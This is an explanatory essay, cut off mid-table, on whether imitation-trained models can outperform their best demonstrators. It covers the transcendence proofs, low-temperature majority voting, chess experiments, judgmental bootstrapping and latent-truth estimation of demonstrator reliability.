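# Can imitation learning exceed its best demonstrator by modeling demonstrator reliability?

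## What counts as beating every demonstrator, and when exact copying cannot do it

Imitation learning trains a computer program to do a task by having it predict what people do. The program receives a record of situations and people's responses to them, and training adjusts it until its predictions fit the record as closely as possible. Nobody tells it which responses were good. Large language models begin their training this way, on mostly human-written text, and some chess programs do too, on the moves of human players.

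The demonstrators are the people whose responses make up the record, and the imitator is the program that learns to predict those responses. An imitator might become better at the task than all of its demonstrators, because they know different things and make different mistakes, and a program trained on all their responses might learn which of them are reliable on which subjects. It isn't obvious whether this can happen, since a copy would seem to be at best as good as the original.

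The examples throughout are chess and question answering. In chess, the demonstrators are players, the situation is a board position, the response is a move, and the score is how well the resulting play does against opponents. In question answering, the demonstrators are people who answer questions, and the score is how often the answers are right or how close they come. A demonstrator's reliability is the probability of being right, overall or on one kind of question. The best demonstrator is the single person with the highest average score on the test questions.

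An imitator outputs a probability for every possible answer, and whether it can beat every demonstrator depends in good part on how those probabilities are turned into one reply. Suppose it gives 70% to Bern and 30% to Zurich as the capital of Switzerland. Plain sampling uses those probabilities unchanged, so it replies Bern 70% of the time. Low-temperature sampling shifts probability toward the most likely answer, and at temperature zero the reply is always Bern.

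### Four standards

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) separates four standards for calling a computer "better than people". Depending on the standard, the computer's error must be no higher than that of the average person, the average of people's answers, the best person, or whoever is best on each question. Error is measured as the squared distance from the right answer. An example with invented numbers shows how the four standards differ.

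| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Ann | 53 | 77 | 23 | 9 |
| Ben | 50 | 89 | 26 | 39 |
| Cal | 41 | 80 | 17 | 30 |
| Average of the three answers | 48 | 82 | 22 | 4 |
| Closest answer on each question | 50 | 80 | 17 or 23 | 3 |

The average person's error is 26, the mean of 9, 39 and 30. An imitator with an error of 20 beats the average person, but this is a weak result because Ann's error is only 9. An imitator with an error of 7 beats Ann, and therefore everyone, but averaging the three people's answers would give a lower error. To match the best person on each question, an imitator must reduce its error to 3 by agreeing with Ben on the first question and Cal on the second.

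In this table the averaged answer beats the best person, but Cunningham points out that these two standards can't be ranked in general. Suppose we reversed the direction of Cal's errors, so that Cal answered 59, 80 and 23. Each person's error would stay the same size, and Ann would still be the best at 9. But Ben and Cal would now tend to miss on the same side, and the averaged answer's error would rise from 4 to 12. A crowd's accuracy depends on how much its members' errors cancel out, which can't be determined from their individual scores.

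The standard that matters here is the best person. Beating the average person is too easy, and the averaged answer varies and can be worse than Ann's. The best person on each question is a much harder standard, because the imitator has to match whoever is right each time, including people who are right by luck. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the other three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise. He thinks a model would need something more to meet the hardest one, and one of his candidates is what he calls interpolation.

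His example of interpolation can be checked by hand. The answer to each question is a sum of three hidden quantities, $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, each with a plus or a minus sign. One person has learned the values of $w_1+w_2+w_3$ and $w_1-w_2+w_3$. Another has learned $w_1+w_2+w_3$ and $w_1+w_2-w_3$. Neither can work out $w_1-w_2-w_3$, but a program trained on both can, by adding the two values that only one person knows and subtracting the value they share. The program gains by combining their facts and doesn't need to judge which person is more reliable, because both were right about everything they said.

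For some tasks, human agreement defines the right answer, which leaves little room to beat every demonstrator. A sentence, for example, means what competent readers take it to mean. Cunningham notes that in content moderation the official right answer is typically a majority vote of paid raters or the considered judgment of a senior employee. A program can still beat individuals at such a task, by being more consistent than they are or because the test compares amateurs against an answer key that experts wrote, but it can't be right where the people who define the answer are all wrong. Many image-recognition tests have a milder form of this weakness. Whether a photograph shows a dog is a matter of fact, but the answer key records what people thought they saw. Cunningham suggests photographing known objects, or blurring pictures after people have identified them, so that the key no longer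 depends on the people being compared. Chess avoids the problem because its rules determine what counts as checkmate, regardless of what anyone believes.

### The ceiling on plain sampling

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) adopt the best-person standard in *Transcendence*. They say an imitator achieves "transcendence" when its average score is strictly higher than every demonstrator's. They first show that this never happens in the simplest setting.

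In that setting there are $k$ demonstrators, and demonstrator $i$ gives answer $y$ to question $x$ with probability $f_i(y\mid x)$. For each question in the training data, one demonstrator is chosen uniformly at random to answer. The data are unlimited and the imitator can represent any set of probabilities, so neither a shortage of examples nor a small network limits how well it can imitate.

Training minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the imitator gives less probability to the answer that actually occurred. With unlimited data the penalty is smallest when the predicted probabilities equal the true frequencies, and the true frequencies are just the average over demonstrators:

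$$\hat f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Now give every answer a score $r(x,y)$, and let $R(f)$ be the average score of someone who answers with the probabilities $f$. To compute $R$, one multiplies each answer's score by its probability and adds up. So if the probabilities are an average of several people's probabilities, the score is the same average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i)\;\le\;\max_i R(f_i)$$

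An imitator that exactly copies a group of demonstrators is right as often as they are on average, so it can't beat the best of them. For example, if three people contribute equally and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the imitator is right 70% of the time. It matches the best of them only if all three are equally good.

The result fits the table above. If Ann, Ben and Cal answer equally often, an imitator under plain sampling gives each person's answer a third of the time, so its expected error is 26, the average of their three errors. A program that used the same predicted probabilities but replied with the mean answer would have an error of 4. Cunningham's optimism doesn't contradict the ceiling of Zhang and colleagues, because Cunningham has in mind a computer that settles on one consistent answer, whereas the proof concerns a program that repeats people's answers at random.

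Three of the assumptions carry the result, and dropping any of them opens a way past it.

One is that nobody alters the sampling. In the Swiss example, plain sampling is right 70% of the time, but always giving the most likely answer from the same predictions is right every time.

Another assumption is that each demonstrator's weight stays the same from question to question. The weights needn't be equal. If Ann supplied half the data and Ben and Cal a quarter each, the imitator's score would be a weighted average of theirs, which can't exceed the highest of the three. The step fails when the weights change with the question, as they do when people mostly answer what they know about. Zhang and colleagues mention this possibility and leave it for later work.

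The proof also assumes that every test question could have appeared in training with any of the demonstrators answering it. If nobody in the data faced a question, there are no answer frequencies to copy, and the imitator has to generalize from other questions. Its answer then need not be a mixture of the answers the demonstrators would have given. It could be worse, or it could be the missing sum in Cunningham's example. This assumption often fails in practice. Zhang and colleagues point out that after about move 15, nearly every chess game is one nobody has played before.

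The ceiling applies only to a model that copies a fixed crowd of demonstrators exactly and then samples from that copy at random. Such a model cannot beat its best demonstrator. Hardly anyone uses a language model in quite that way, though plain sampling on familiar questions comes close.

### A model of the mistakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar limit while asking how a machine could learn what a person wants by watching what the person does. He simplified the problem to what he calls the easy goal inference problem, which assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants.

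The table leaves nothing more to learn about the person's behavior, but Christiano argues that the problem remains wide open. He writes that a perfectly accurate model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther," even though ordinary machine learning treats a more accurate model as a better one. To do better than the person, a machine needs an account of which parts of the behavior are mistakes, so that it can discard them. Predictive accuracy can't show whether that account is right. For example, if a chess player falls into the same opening trap every time, "wants to win and misjudges this position" and "wants to lose a knight here" predict the same moves, so no amount of data about the moves can distinguish the two explanations.

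Christiano observes that researchers had used simple models of error, either random noise added to good behavior or choices that only tend toward the better option. He grants that these work well enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company, where people depart from the ideal in ways nobody knows how to write down.

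An imitator with many demonstrators is in an easier position in one respect, because the aim in chess and in factual questions isn't in doubt. That player plainly didn't mean to lose the knight. The imitator still has to tell which answers are wrong, and it can use disagreement among the demonstrators, which one person's table lacks. If nine players avoid the trap and one walks into it, that is some evidence about who is mistaken. But it is evidence only under an assumption, such as that demonstrators make different errors but agree on right answers. That assumption is a crude error model, and low-temperature sampling applies it implicitly. If all ten players fall into the trap, an imitator relying on the same assumption will be fully confident in the wrong move.

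Christiano's conclusion needs a qualification when there are many demonstrators. If the people who write about tax law are mostly tax lawyers, and the people who write about chess are mostly chess players, an exact copy of the whole record will answer tax questions like a tax lawyer and chess questions like a chess player. It may beat every demonstrator overall without explicitly modeling anyone's mistakes, but it still relies on filtering that the demonstrators did themselves by keeping quiet about things they didn't understand.

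### Predicting people and doing the task

Predicting what a person will write can be harder than writing it, which gives some support to the argument that very good prediction must amount to very good performance. For example, a web page may print a large number followed by its two prime factors. The writer only had to multiply the factors together, but a program that predicts the page from left to right has to find them.

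A model can predict demonstrators well and still do the task badly. In a chess position where most weak players drop a knight, an excellent predictor of weak players puts most of its probability on dropping the knight, so predicting them better makes it play worse. Cunningham gives a milder, hypothetical example: a language model has picked up a regularity in astronomical records that no astronomer has noticed. Asked where Venus will be on June 16, it answers as an astronomer would, without the regularity. Given the opening of an observation log, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the same model might fill in the true position, because continuing the log requires predicting the sky rather than an astronomer's answer.

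In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each next token (a word or a piece of a word) in web text before seeing it. The guesses were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored 56% on the same text, and a model roughly a thousandth of its size did better than every participant. Practice hardly helped, since seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, over around five hours, still scored between 26% and 32%. The gap narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words, so some of it may have come from the way the models split up text. Even so, people generally regarded these models as worse than humans at answering questions and writing code, so being superhuman at next-token prediction, the task imitation trains, hadn't made them superhuman at much else.

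Newer figures show models getting better at tasks with little change in how well they predict text. Developers measure prediction skill by pretraining loss, the cross-entropy on text the model hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's published losses as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models became far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that two models from that period, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that among open-weight models, capability at a fixed loss has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier.

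The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle the question, because the model that produced them wasn't trained by imitation alone. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents results on ten long-standing open problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, all from an internal version of its model Astra. No demonstrator had those proofs to copy, so they would settle the question if Astra were a pure imitator. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, a stage in which the developer grades what the model produces and training makes high-graded output more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) describes the same division at Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He writes that pretraining loss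 doesn't depend on the reinforcement stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. In mathematics and programming, a grader can often check the result against a known answer or by running the code, and an imitator doesn't get that information. Chess programs that learn by playing against themselves are an older example, and Cunningham excludes them because they observe directly whether they have won.

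Imitation may still have contributed substantially to the mathematical results. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, says that the other methods the company uses are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Prediction also improved in the year of the results. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate from OpenAI's figures that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Prediction and the other methods improved together, and we can't tell from the finished proofs how much each contributed.

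A clean test needs a model that never goes through the second stage, demonstrators with known scores, and a task whose right answers don't depend on what people believe. Zhang and colleagues' chess models come close to meeting these conditions. They learned only to predict the text of games between players below a rating cap, and two of the three played well above their cap, though only at low temperature.

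## Cancelling scattered errors by giving the most common answer

Lowering the temperature leaves an imitator's predictions unchanged, so whatever let the chess models outplay the players they learned from must already have been in those predictions. The models likely improved because players blunder in different ways but often agree on the good move, which a model picks more often when it chooses less randomly.

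### How a lower temperature becomes a vote

Let $p(y)$ be the probability that the imitator predicts for answer $y$. At temperature $\tau$, it gives that answer with probability

$$p_\tau(y)=\frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}p(y')^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. At $\tau=0.5$ the formula squares every probability and rescales the results so that they add up to one, and at $\tau=0.25$ it uses the fourth power. An answer that was four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely at $\tau=0.5$ and 256 times as likely at $\tau=0.25$. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, so the top answer ends up with all the probability. If several answers tie for the top, they share it equally. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula in their proof, but it has the same limit.

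A perfect imitator's probabilities match the demonstrators' answer frequencies, so picking its most probable answer means picking the one with the most votes. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the winning answer may have well under half the votes. Demonstrators who supplied more data get more votes, regardless of skill.

Suppose 40% of players find the right move in each of two chess positions. In the first, six wrong moves are each chosen by 10% of players. In the second, 45% choose one tempting mistake, and the remaining 15% are split among three other moves.

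| Temperature | Scattered errors: right move | Tempting mistake: right move | Tempting mistake: the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% | 55% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% | 62% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 24% | 76% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

In the first position, most players are wrong, but their mistakes differ, so the right move is still the most common. In the second, just as many players find the right move, but more of them make the same tempting mistake, so at temperature zero the imitator never plays the right move. Lowering the temperature slightly helps a little even there, because it makes the stray moves rarer before the tempting mistake crowds out the right move. The probabilities alone don't show whether the most common move is right or a popular mistake.

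If every answer is either right or wrong and there are no ties, the imitator's score at temperature zero is the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. If 70 questions in 100 resemble the first position and 30 resemble the second, it scores 70%. That beats every demonstrator if they are all right 40% of the time, but not if one of them is right 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if always giving the most likely answer beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any temperature below some positive level.

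Giving the most common answer can even produce the right move when each demonstrator usually gets it wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben each play the right move 45% of the time and otherwise make one particular mistake, but Ann's mistake is different from Ben's. An imitator that learned from only one of them would always make that player's mistake. In their combined record, the right move appears 45% of the time and each mistake 27.5%, so an imitator that learned from both would always play the right move.

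Zhang and colleagues prove that an imitator can beat even a single noisy demonstrator, one who sometimes plays the best move and otherwise picks a move at random. If a player picks at random 60% of the time in a position with 20 legal moves, the right move comes up 43% of the time (40% on purpose and 3% by luck), and each wrong move comes up 3% of the time. At temperature zero, an imitator with enough of this player's games would always choose the player's most common move, which is the right one.

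With unlimited data, choosing the most common move works however often the player lapses, as long as the lapses are random. It fails for a player who falls into the same opening trap every time, because all of that player's moves in that position are the same mistake.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on games played between January and October 2023 on Lichess, a free online chess server. The full collection holds about a billion games. They trained three models, each with 50 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Each model was trained only on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and the models were called ChessFormer 1000, 1300 and 1500 accordingly. The training text recorded each game as a string of characters giving the moves and then the result. It included no ratings, pictures of the board or rules, so the models had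 to infer the positions of the pieces and the legal moves from the text alone.

Because the strings include the results, the training is not quite pure imitation of moves. A model that learns to predict who won may learn something about which positions are good. But the result comes after the moves in each string, and the researchers never rewarded a model for winning or asked it to play like a winner.

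The researchers measured playing strength by running 300 games per model against three weakened settings of Stockfish, a strong chess engine. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the researchers elsewhere put ChessFormer 1000 at about 1450. Even the lower figure is 450 rating points above anyone in that model's training data, and a player with that advantage should win roughly nine of every ten game points. ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed the 1500 rating cap on its training data at any temperature.

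To find where the improvement came from, they then took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at the lowest temperature. At each of its turns, they drew 100 alternative moves from the same model under plain sampling. Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after each move.

| ChessFormer 1000 | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of winning | 37.8% | 38.8% | 40.0% |
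| Move was Stockfish's first choice | 22.6% | 25.1% | 29.6% |
| Move was among Stockfish's top five | 56.3% | 60.4% | 66.9% |

The gain in winning chances averages 2.15 percentage points per move. The model made about 38 moves a game, so small gains can add up to a jump of 450 rating points. The gain is also very uneven, because lowering the temperature made little difference in most positions but added more than five points in a few. Zhang and colleagues connect this with the way weak players lose, which is to play reasonably for a while and then blunder at a critical moment. In one of their examples, Black has a single rook move that avoids heavy losses, and the model's choice converges on it as the temperature falls. If different players blunder differently at such a moment, choosing the most common move removes the blunders.

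They attribute the failure of ChessFormer 1500 to a lack of diversity in its training data. They hypothesize that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors. Most of the errors at 1500 would then be ones that players share. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in the same position, and found the most variation in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500.

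This evidence is weaker than the main result. The researchers could measure the spread only in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which leaves out most of the middle of the game, where many games are decided. Better players should also agree more simply because more of them find the good move, so a smaller spread doesn't show that their remaining errors coincide. None of the three models got clearly past 1500, but a network this small that isn't given the board position might have a limit near there whatever games it learned from. Training a much larger network on the same games would help to tell the two explanations apart.

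A simulation in the same paper varied diversity directly. Five artificial demonstrators sorted lists of 100 numbers into ten classes, each using the correct rule with its own random distortion. A model trained on their answers beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. The researchers also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' scores on questions about Wikipedia passages. This agrees with the chess result but doesn't test whether the models beat their demonstrators, because nobody knows how the people who wrote the training text would have scored.

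Zhang and colleagues describe the effect as removing errors, and they say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not devise. Voting can select only an answer that somebody was likely to give. This holds even in an unfamiliar chess position, where the model has no record of players' choices and has to estimate what they would have been.

### Demonstrators who are wrong four times in five

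The vote can succeed even with very poor demonstrators if their errors scatter widely enough. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* using a small artificial world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, an online database, and gave the people, countries and other things in it fictional names so that a language model couldn't already know the facts. They then gave each simulated demonstrator its own version of the network. Each fact stayed correct with a fixed probability, and otherwise they replaced an item in it with another of the same kind, such as one country with another.

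The demonstrators "wrote" ten million short paragraphs stating what they believed, and the researchers trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on them. They then tested the model by having it complete sentences stating the true facts. With 100 demonstrators who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature zero. With plain sampling, its accuracy stayed close to the demonstrators' own, as expected from the ceiling described in the previous section.

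Simple counting explains most of this. On a typical fact, about 20 of the 100 demonstrators are right and about 80 are wrong. If the wrong ones spread over 40 possible answers, each wrong answer gets about two votes, and the right answer wins by 20 to 2. With only five demonstrators, the right answer would typically get one vote, tying with four different wrong answers. Unlike the noisy chess player, a single demonstrator would be no use here, because each demonstrator has fixed beliefs and repeats any false ones in every paragraph.

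The 80% figure depends on the researchers having corrupted each demonstrator's facts independently, so that no false belief was more popular than chance would make it. If 30 of the 80 wrong demonstrators had picked up the same false belief from a common source, that belief would have beaten the correct answer by 30 votes to 20. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who aren't experts on a subject often share misconceptions about it, so a majority vote can't always be relied on. The experiment shows that the vote works when errors are independent, even if the demonstrators know very little, but it provides no evidence about how often people's errors are independent.

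### Replacing a judge with a model of the judge

Psychologists found a similar effect in human judgment decades before language models, and they call it judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical method of resampling). A researcher asks an expert to judge many cases, fits a simple formula that predicts the expert's judgments, and then uses the formula in place of the expert. The formula often does better than the expert, even though the researcher fits it without using any information about which judgments were right.

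Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to that clinician's ratings. He then measured how well the clinicians' ratings and the formulas' predictions correlated with the patients' actual diagnoses. For 86% of the clinicians, the formula was more accurate than the clinician. When he fitted the formulas on half the patients and tested them on the other half, the figure was still 86%. When he fitted them on only a tenth, it was 72%.

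The formula wins because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is tired or distracted may rate the same profile differently on two occasions, while a weighted sum always gives the same answer. But the formula also loses something, because a clinician may notice a meaningful combination of scores that no weighted sum can express. Goldberg worked out the balance between the two:

$$r_{\text{formula}}-r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e(1-R_s)\;-\;C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

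Here $r$ is the correlation with the true diagnosis. $R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the true diagnosis, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's diagnoses. $G$ measures how closely the judge's weighted sum tracks the best one. $C$ measures whether the judge's departures from the formula contain insight. The first term is the formula's gain from consistency, and the second is its loss from leaving out that insight.

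For the typical clinician, $R_s$ was 0.77, $R_e$ was 0.46, $G$ was 0.68 and $C$ was 0.08. Consistency therefore added about 0.07 to the formula's correlation and the lost insight subtracted about 0.045, for a net gain of roughly 0.03. The typical formula's correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician.

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined this kind of analysis with results from many studies and concluded that a formula will slightly outperform the judge it models under almost any realistic conditions. People could therefore use such a formula without checking it against outcomes, which is useful because outcomes are often missing where a formula is most needed. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, is more selective and recommends the method for complex situations in which judgments are unreliable but have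 some validity.

Later reviews mostly support Camerer, including his claim that the gain is slight. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from diagnosing heart disease to predicting stock prices. The formulas did better than the judges in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07, with 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts. After correcting for measurement error and similar problems, they estimated a gain of 0.23, but that figure comes from a smaller set of 44 tasks and isn't directly comparable. In the corrected results, experts gained more than novices, so it is hard to say which group benefits more. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, found a similar gap across 259 task settings, many of them in laboratories, with an average correlation of 0.55 for the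 judges and 0.64 for the formulas.

All these averages compare a formula with the judge it copies, who is much easier to beat than the best judge available. Goldberg's data also allow a comparison with the best judge.

| | Correlation with the true diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Best possible weighted sum | 0.46 |
| Best formula copied from one clinician | 0.43 |
| Best clinician | 0.39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | 0.35 |
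| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Typical formula | 0.31 |
| Typical clinician | 0.28 |

The formula copied from the average rating is the closest thing here to an imitator trained on a whole crowd, and it did worse than the best clinician. Four of the 29 clinicians also beat the average rating itself. One formula, copied from a clinician whose own correlation was only 0.36, did beat all 29 clinicians, but Goldberg needed the true diagnoses to identify it.

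Copying the clinicians' average judgment gained nothing, because averaging 29 people had already removed most of the inconsistency. The result was still well below 0.46, which a weighted sum of the same 11 scores could have reached. The gap remained because the clinicians as a group gave the wrong weights to some of the scores, and removing random error doesn't correct wrong weights. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser, who warned that a formula copied from judges will reproduce any misconceptions the judges share.

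A recent experiment suggests how much of people's error is scatter. Hardy, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving out-of-population prediction*, asked 1,440 Americans to estimate the average high temperature in each month of the year for cities around the world, and fitted a smooth curve to each person's 12 estimates for a city. The curve was more accurate than the original estimates, but smoothing removed only about 5% of the average error. It removed 0.75°F of 16.1°F among people who worked alone, and 0.63°F of 12.7°F among people who could consult figures for an American city. Averaging the estimates for neighboring months worked about as well. Smoothing can't correct mistakes like not knowing that July is winter in Sydney, which puts the curve's peak in the wrong half of the year.

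The psychologist Dawes proposed a different explanation for why the formulas win. Almost any weighted sum may outperform human judges if each weight has the right sign, so the advantage might come mostly from the form of the equation and little from removing errors in a particular judge's opinions. His paper *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* expanded on the idea and grouped formulas copied from judges with others whose weights are far from optimal, such as weights chosen by intuition. If he is right, these studies are weaker evidence for imitation in general, because a neural network that predicts chess moves or text isn't restricted to weighted sums and so wouldn't get that advantage.

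A fitted weighted sum also removes random variation because it outputs the judge's expected rating, whereas a language model does so only when sampled at a low temperature.

### Likely words and complete answers

So far each answer has been a single choice, but language models write answers one piece at a time, and the temperature applies to each piece. Choosing the most likely next piece every time doesn't necessarily produce the most likely complete answer.

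The chess models write moves one character at a time, so different mistakes that share a first letter can together outvote the right move. In chess notation, a queen move begins with Q and a knight move with N. Suppose 40% of players make the right move, a queen move, and the other 60% divide equally among three wrong knight moves. The queen move has twice as many votes as any other move. But 60% of the recorded moves begin with N, so at temperature zero the model writes N and then has to choose among the three knight moves. The proof by Zhang and colleagues treats a move as a single choice, so their experiment only approximates the vote that the proof describes.

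Finding the most likely complete text wouldn't fully solve the problem either, because people can express the same answer in different ways. Suppose the right answer to an arithmetic problem is 36. Half of an imitator's responses reach 36 by five different routes, each with a probability of 10%. Another 30% are the same short text, which answers 34, and the rest are scattered. The most likely text then gives the wrong answer, even though 36 is the most common answer.

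The alternative is to vote over complete answers. The imitator writes many full responses under plain sampling or something close to it, and a program extracts the final answer from each and picks the most common one. In the arithmetic example, 36 wins the vote by 50% to 30%, because the program ignores which route led to each answer. In the chess example, the queen move wins. Abreu and colleagues cite work by two other groups that improved models' performance by majority vote over their outputs. Voting takes more computation because the model has to write many responses to give one answer. It also requires a way to recognize when two responses give the same answer, which is easy for numbers and chess moves but much harder for essays.

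For essays, it isn't clear that the most common choice is the best one. The online post *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* argues that the difference between the most likely next word and the word a person actually wrote is noise, so a model can write better text than it learned from by leaving the noise out. Commenters objected that the difference might sometimes be creativity, and one mentioned a blogger who tries to make each sentence as surprising as possible. Another agreed that removing noise could take a model beyond human reasoning, but saw no reason why bias shouldn't account for most human error.

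Bias is a problem for voting over complete answers too. Drawing more responses only gives a more precise estimate of what the imitator predicts people would say. If 45% of its responses contain the same tempting mistake and 40% are right, the right answer may win by luck in a sample of ten, but the mistake will almost certainly win in a sample of a thousand.

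## Estimating who is reliable from agreement alone

Choosing the most common answer fails when more people make the same tempting mistake than find the right answer. A vote that gives more weight to better-informed people might still succeed, but the imitator has to work out who they are, normally without an answer key to check people against.

Agreement between people can replace the answer key if the record shows who gave each answer. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to do this for medical records, where doctors may disagree about a patient whose true condition nobody knows. In one example, five anesthetists rated 45 patients' health before surgery. Dawid and Skene treated the true condition as a hidden quantity and the doctors' ratings as noisy evidence of it. This kind of statistical model is called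 a latent-truth model.

In the simplest model, every question has a right yes-or-no answer that we can't see. Person $i$ gives the right answer with probability $p_i$, which is the same for every question. The model also assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the right answer is fixed, learning that one person got it wrong doesn't change the chance that another did. People's answers still tend to match, but only because they all depend on the right answer.

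### How much each vote should count

Suppose for now that we know everyone's reliability, and that yes and no are equally likely before anyone answers. Ann is right 90% of the time, so she is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no. Her yes multiplies the odds on yes by nine. Ben and Cal are each right 80% of the time, so each of their answers changes the odds by a factor of four. Because their answers are conditionally independent, we can multiply these factors. If Ann says yes and the other two say no, the odds on yes are 9 to 16, so we should choose no.

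Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each person's vote gets the weight

$$w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

We add up the weights behind each answer and choose the one with the larger total. Ann's weight is 2.20, and Ben and Cal have 1.39 each. Someone who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and someone who flips a coin has a weight of zero. A person who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their yes counts as evidence for no.

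Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no other rule is right more often under these assumptions. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) gives a short proof. For any pattern of answers, the weighted vote picks whichever possible truth makes that pattern more probable. A rule that sometimes picked the one that makes it less probable would be right less often.

This table compares the best person with two kinds of vote in three groups.

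| Reliabilities | Best person | Plain majority | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.900 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.786 | 0.900 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.931 |

The combined vote of Ann, Ben and Cal is more accurate than Ann alone, but the weighted vote always matches the plain majority because any two of them outweigh the third.

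When four people at 60% join Ann instead, a plain majority vote is much less accurate than she is. A weighted vote does only as well as she does, because the other four have a combined weight of 1.62, less than her 2.20, so her answer always wins. It would take six such people to outvote her, and they would all have to agree. Adding six would raise the group's accuracy only from 90% to 90.1%.

In the mixed group, weighting lets Ben and Cal outvote Ann if at least one of the two weaker people sides with them, but otherwise gives the weaker people little influence. Neither following Ann alone nor taking a plain vote does both. When everyone is better than chance, an optimally weighted group beats its best member exactly when the other members' weights add up to more than the best member's. So even if we know who is reliable, the group can beat its best member only if the others together know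 enough to correct that person's mistakes.

Berend and Kontorovich measure a group's strength by adding up $(p_i-\tfrac12)w_i$ over its members, where $p_i$ is the probability that member $i$ is right and $w_i=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$. They prove that the chance of a wrong verdict is small only when this total is large. A member who is right 90% of the time contributes 0.88 and one who is right 60% of the time contributes 0.04, so about 22 of the weaker members add as much as one of the stronger.

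Estimated reliabilities can produce extreme weights when there is little evidence. Someone who answered three out of three test questions correctly has an estimated reliability of 100%, so the formula gives that person infinite weight. With so little evidence, one can instead use $\hat p_i-\tfrac12$ as the weight, where $\hat p_i$ is the estimate. This keeps the weights finite, but the group can no longer make full use of one outstanding member.

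### Guessing the answers and scoring the people

If we knew the right answers, we could work out everyone's reliability by counting. If we knew everyone's reliability, we could work out the probable answers with the weighted vote. Dawid and Skene's method starts with a guess and alternates between these two steps:

1. Guess the right answer to each question, usually by majority vote.
2. Score each person by how often they agree with the guesses.
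3. Treat the scores as reliabilities, and use them to calculate the probability that each question's answer is yes.
4. Score everyone again, giving partial credit. If the probability of yes is 75%, a person who said yes gets 0.75 of a point and a person who said no gets 0.25.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

Here is what happens to Ann, Ben and Cal if they answer an unlimited number of questions.

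| | Ann | Ben and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 0.900 | 0.840 |
| After one reweighting | 0.890 | 0.813 |
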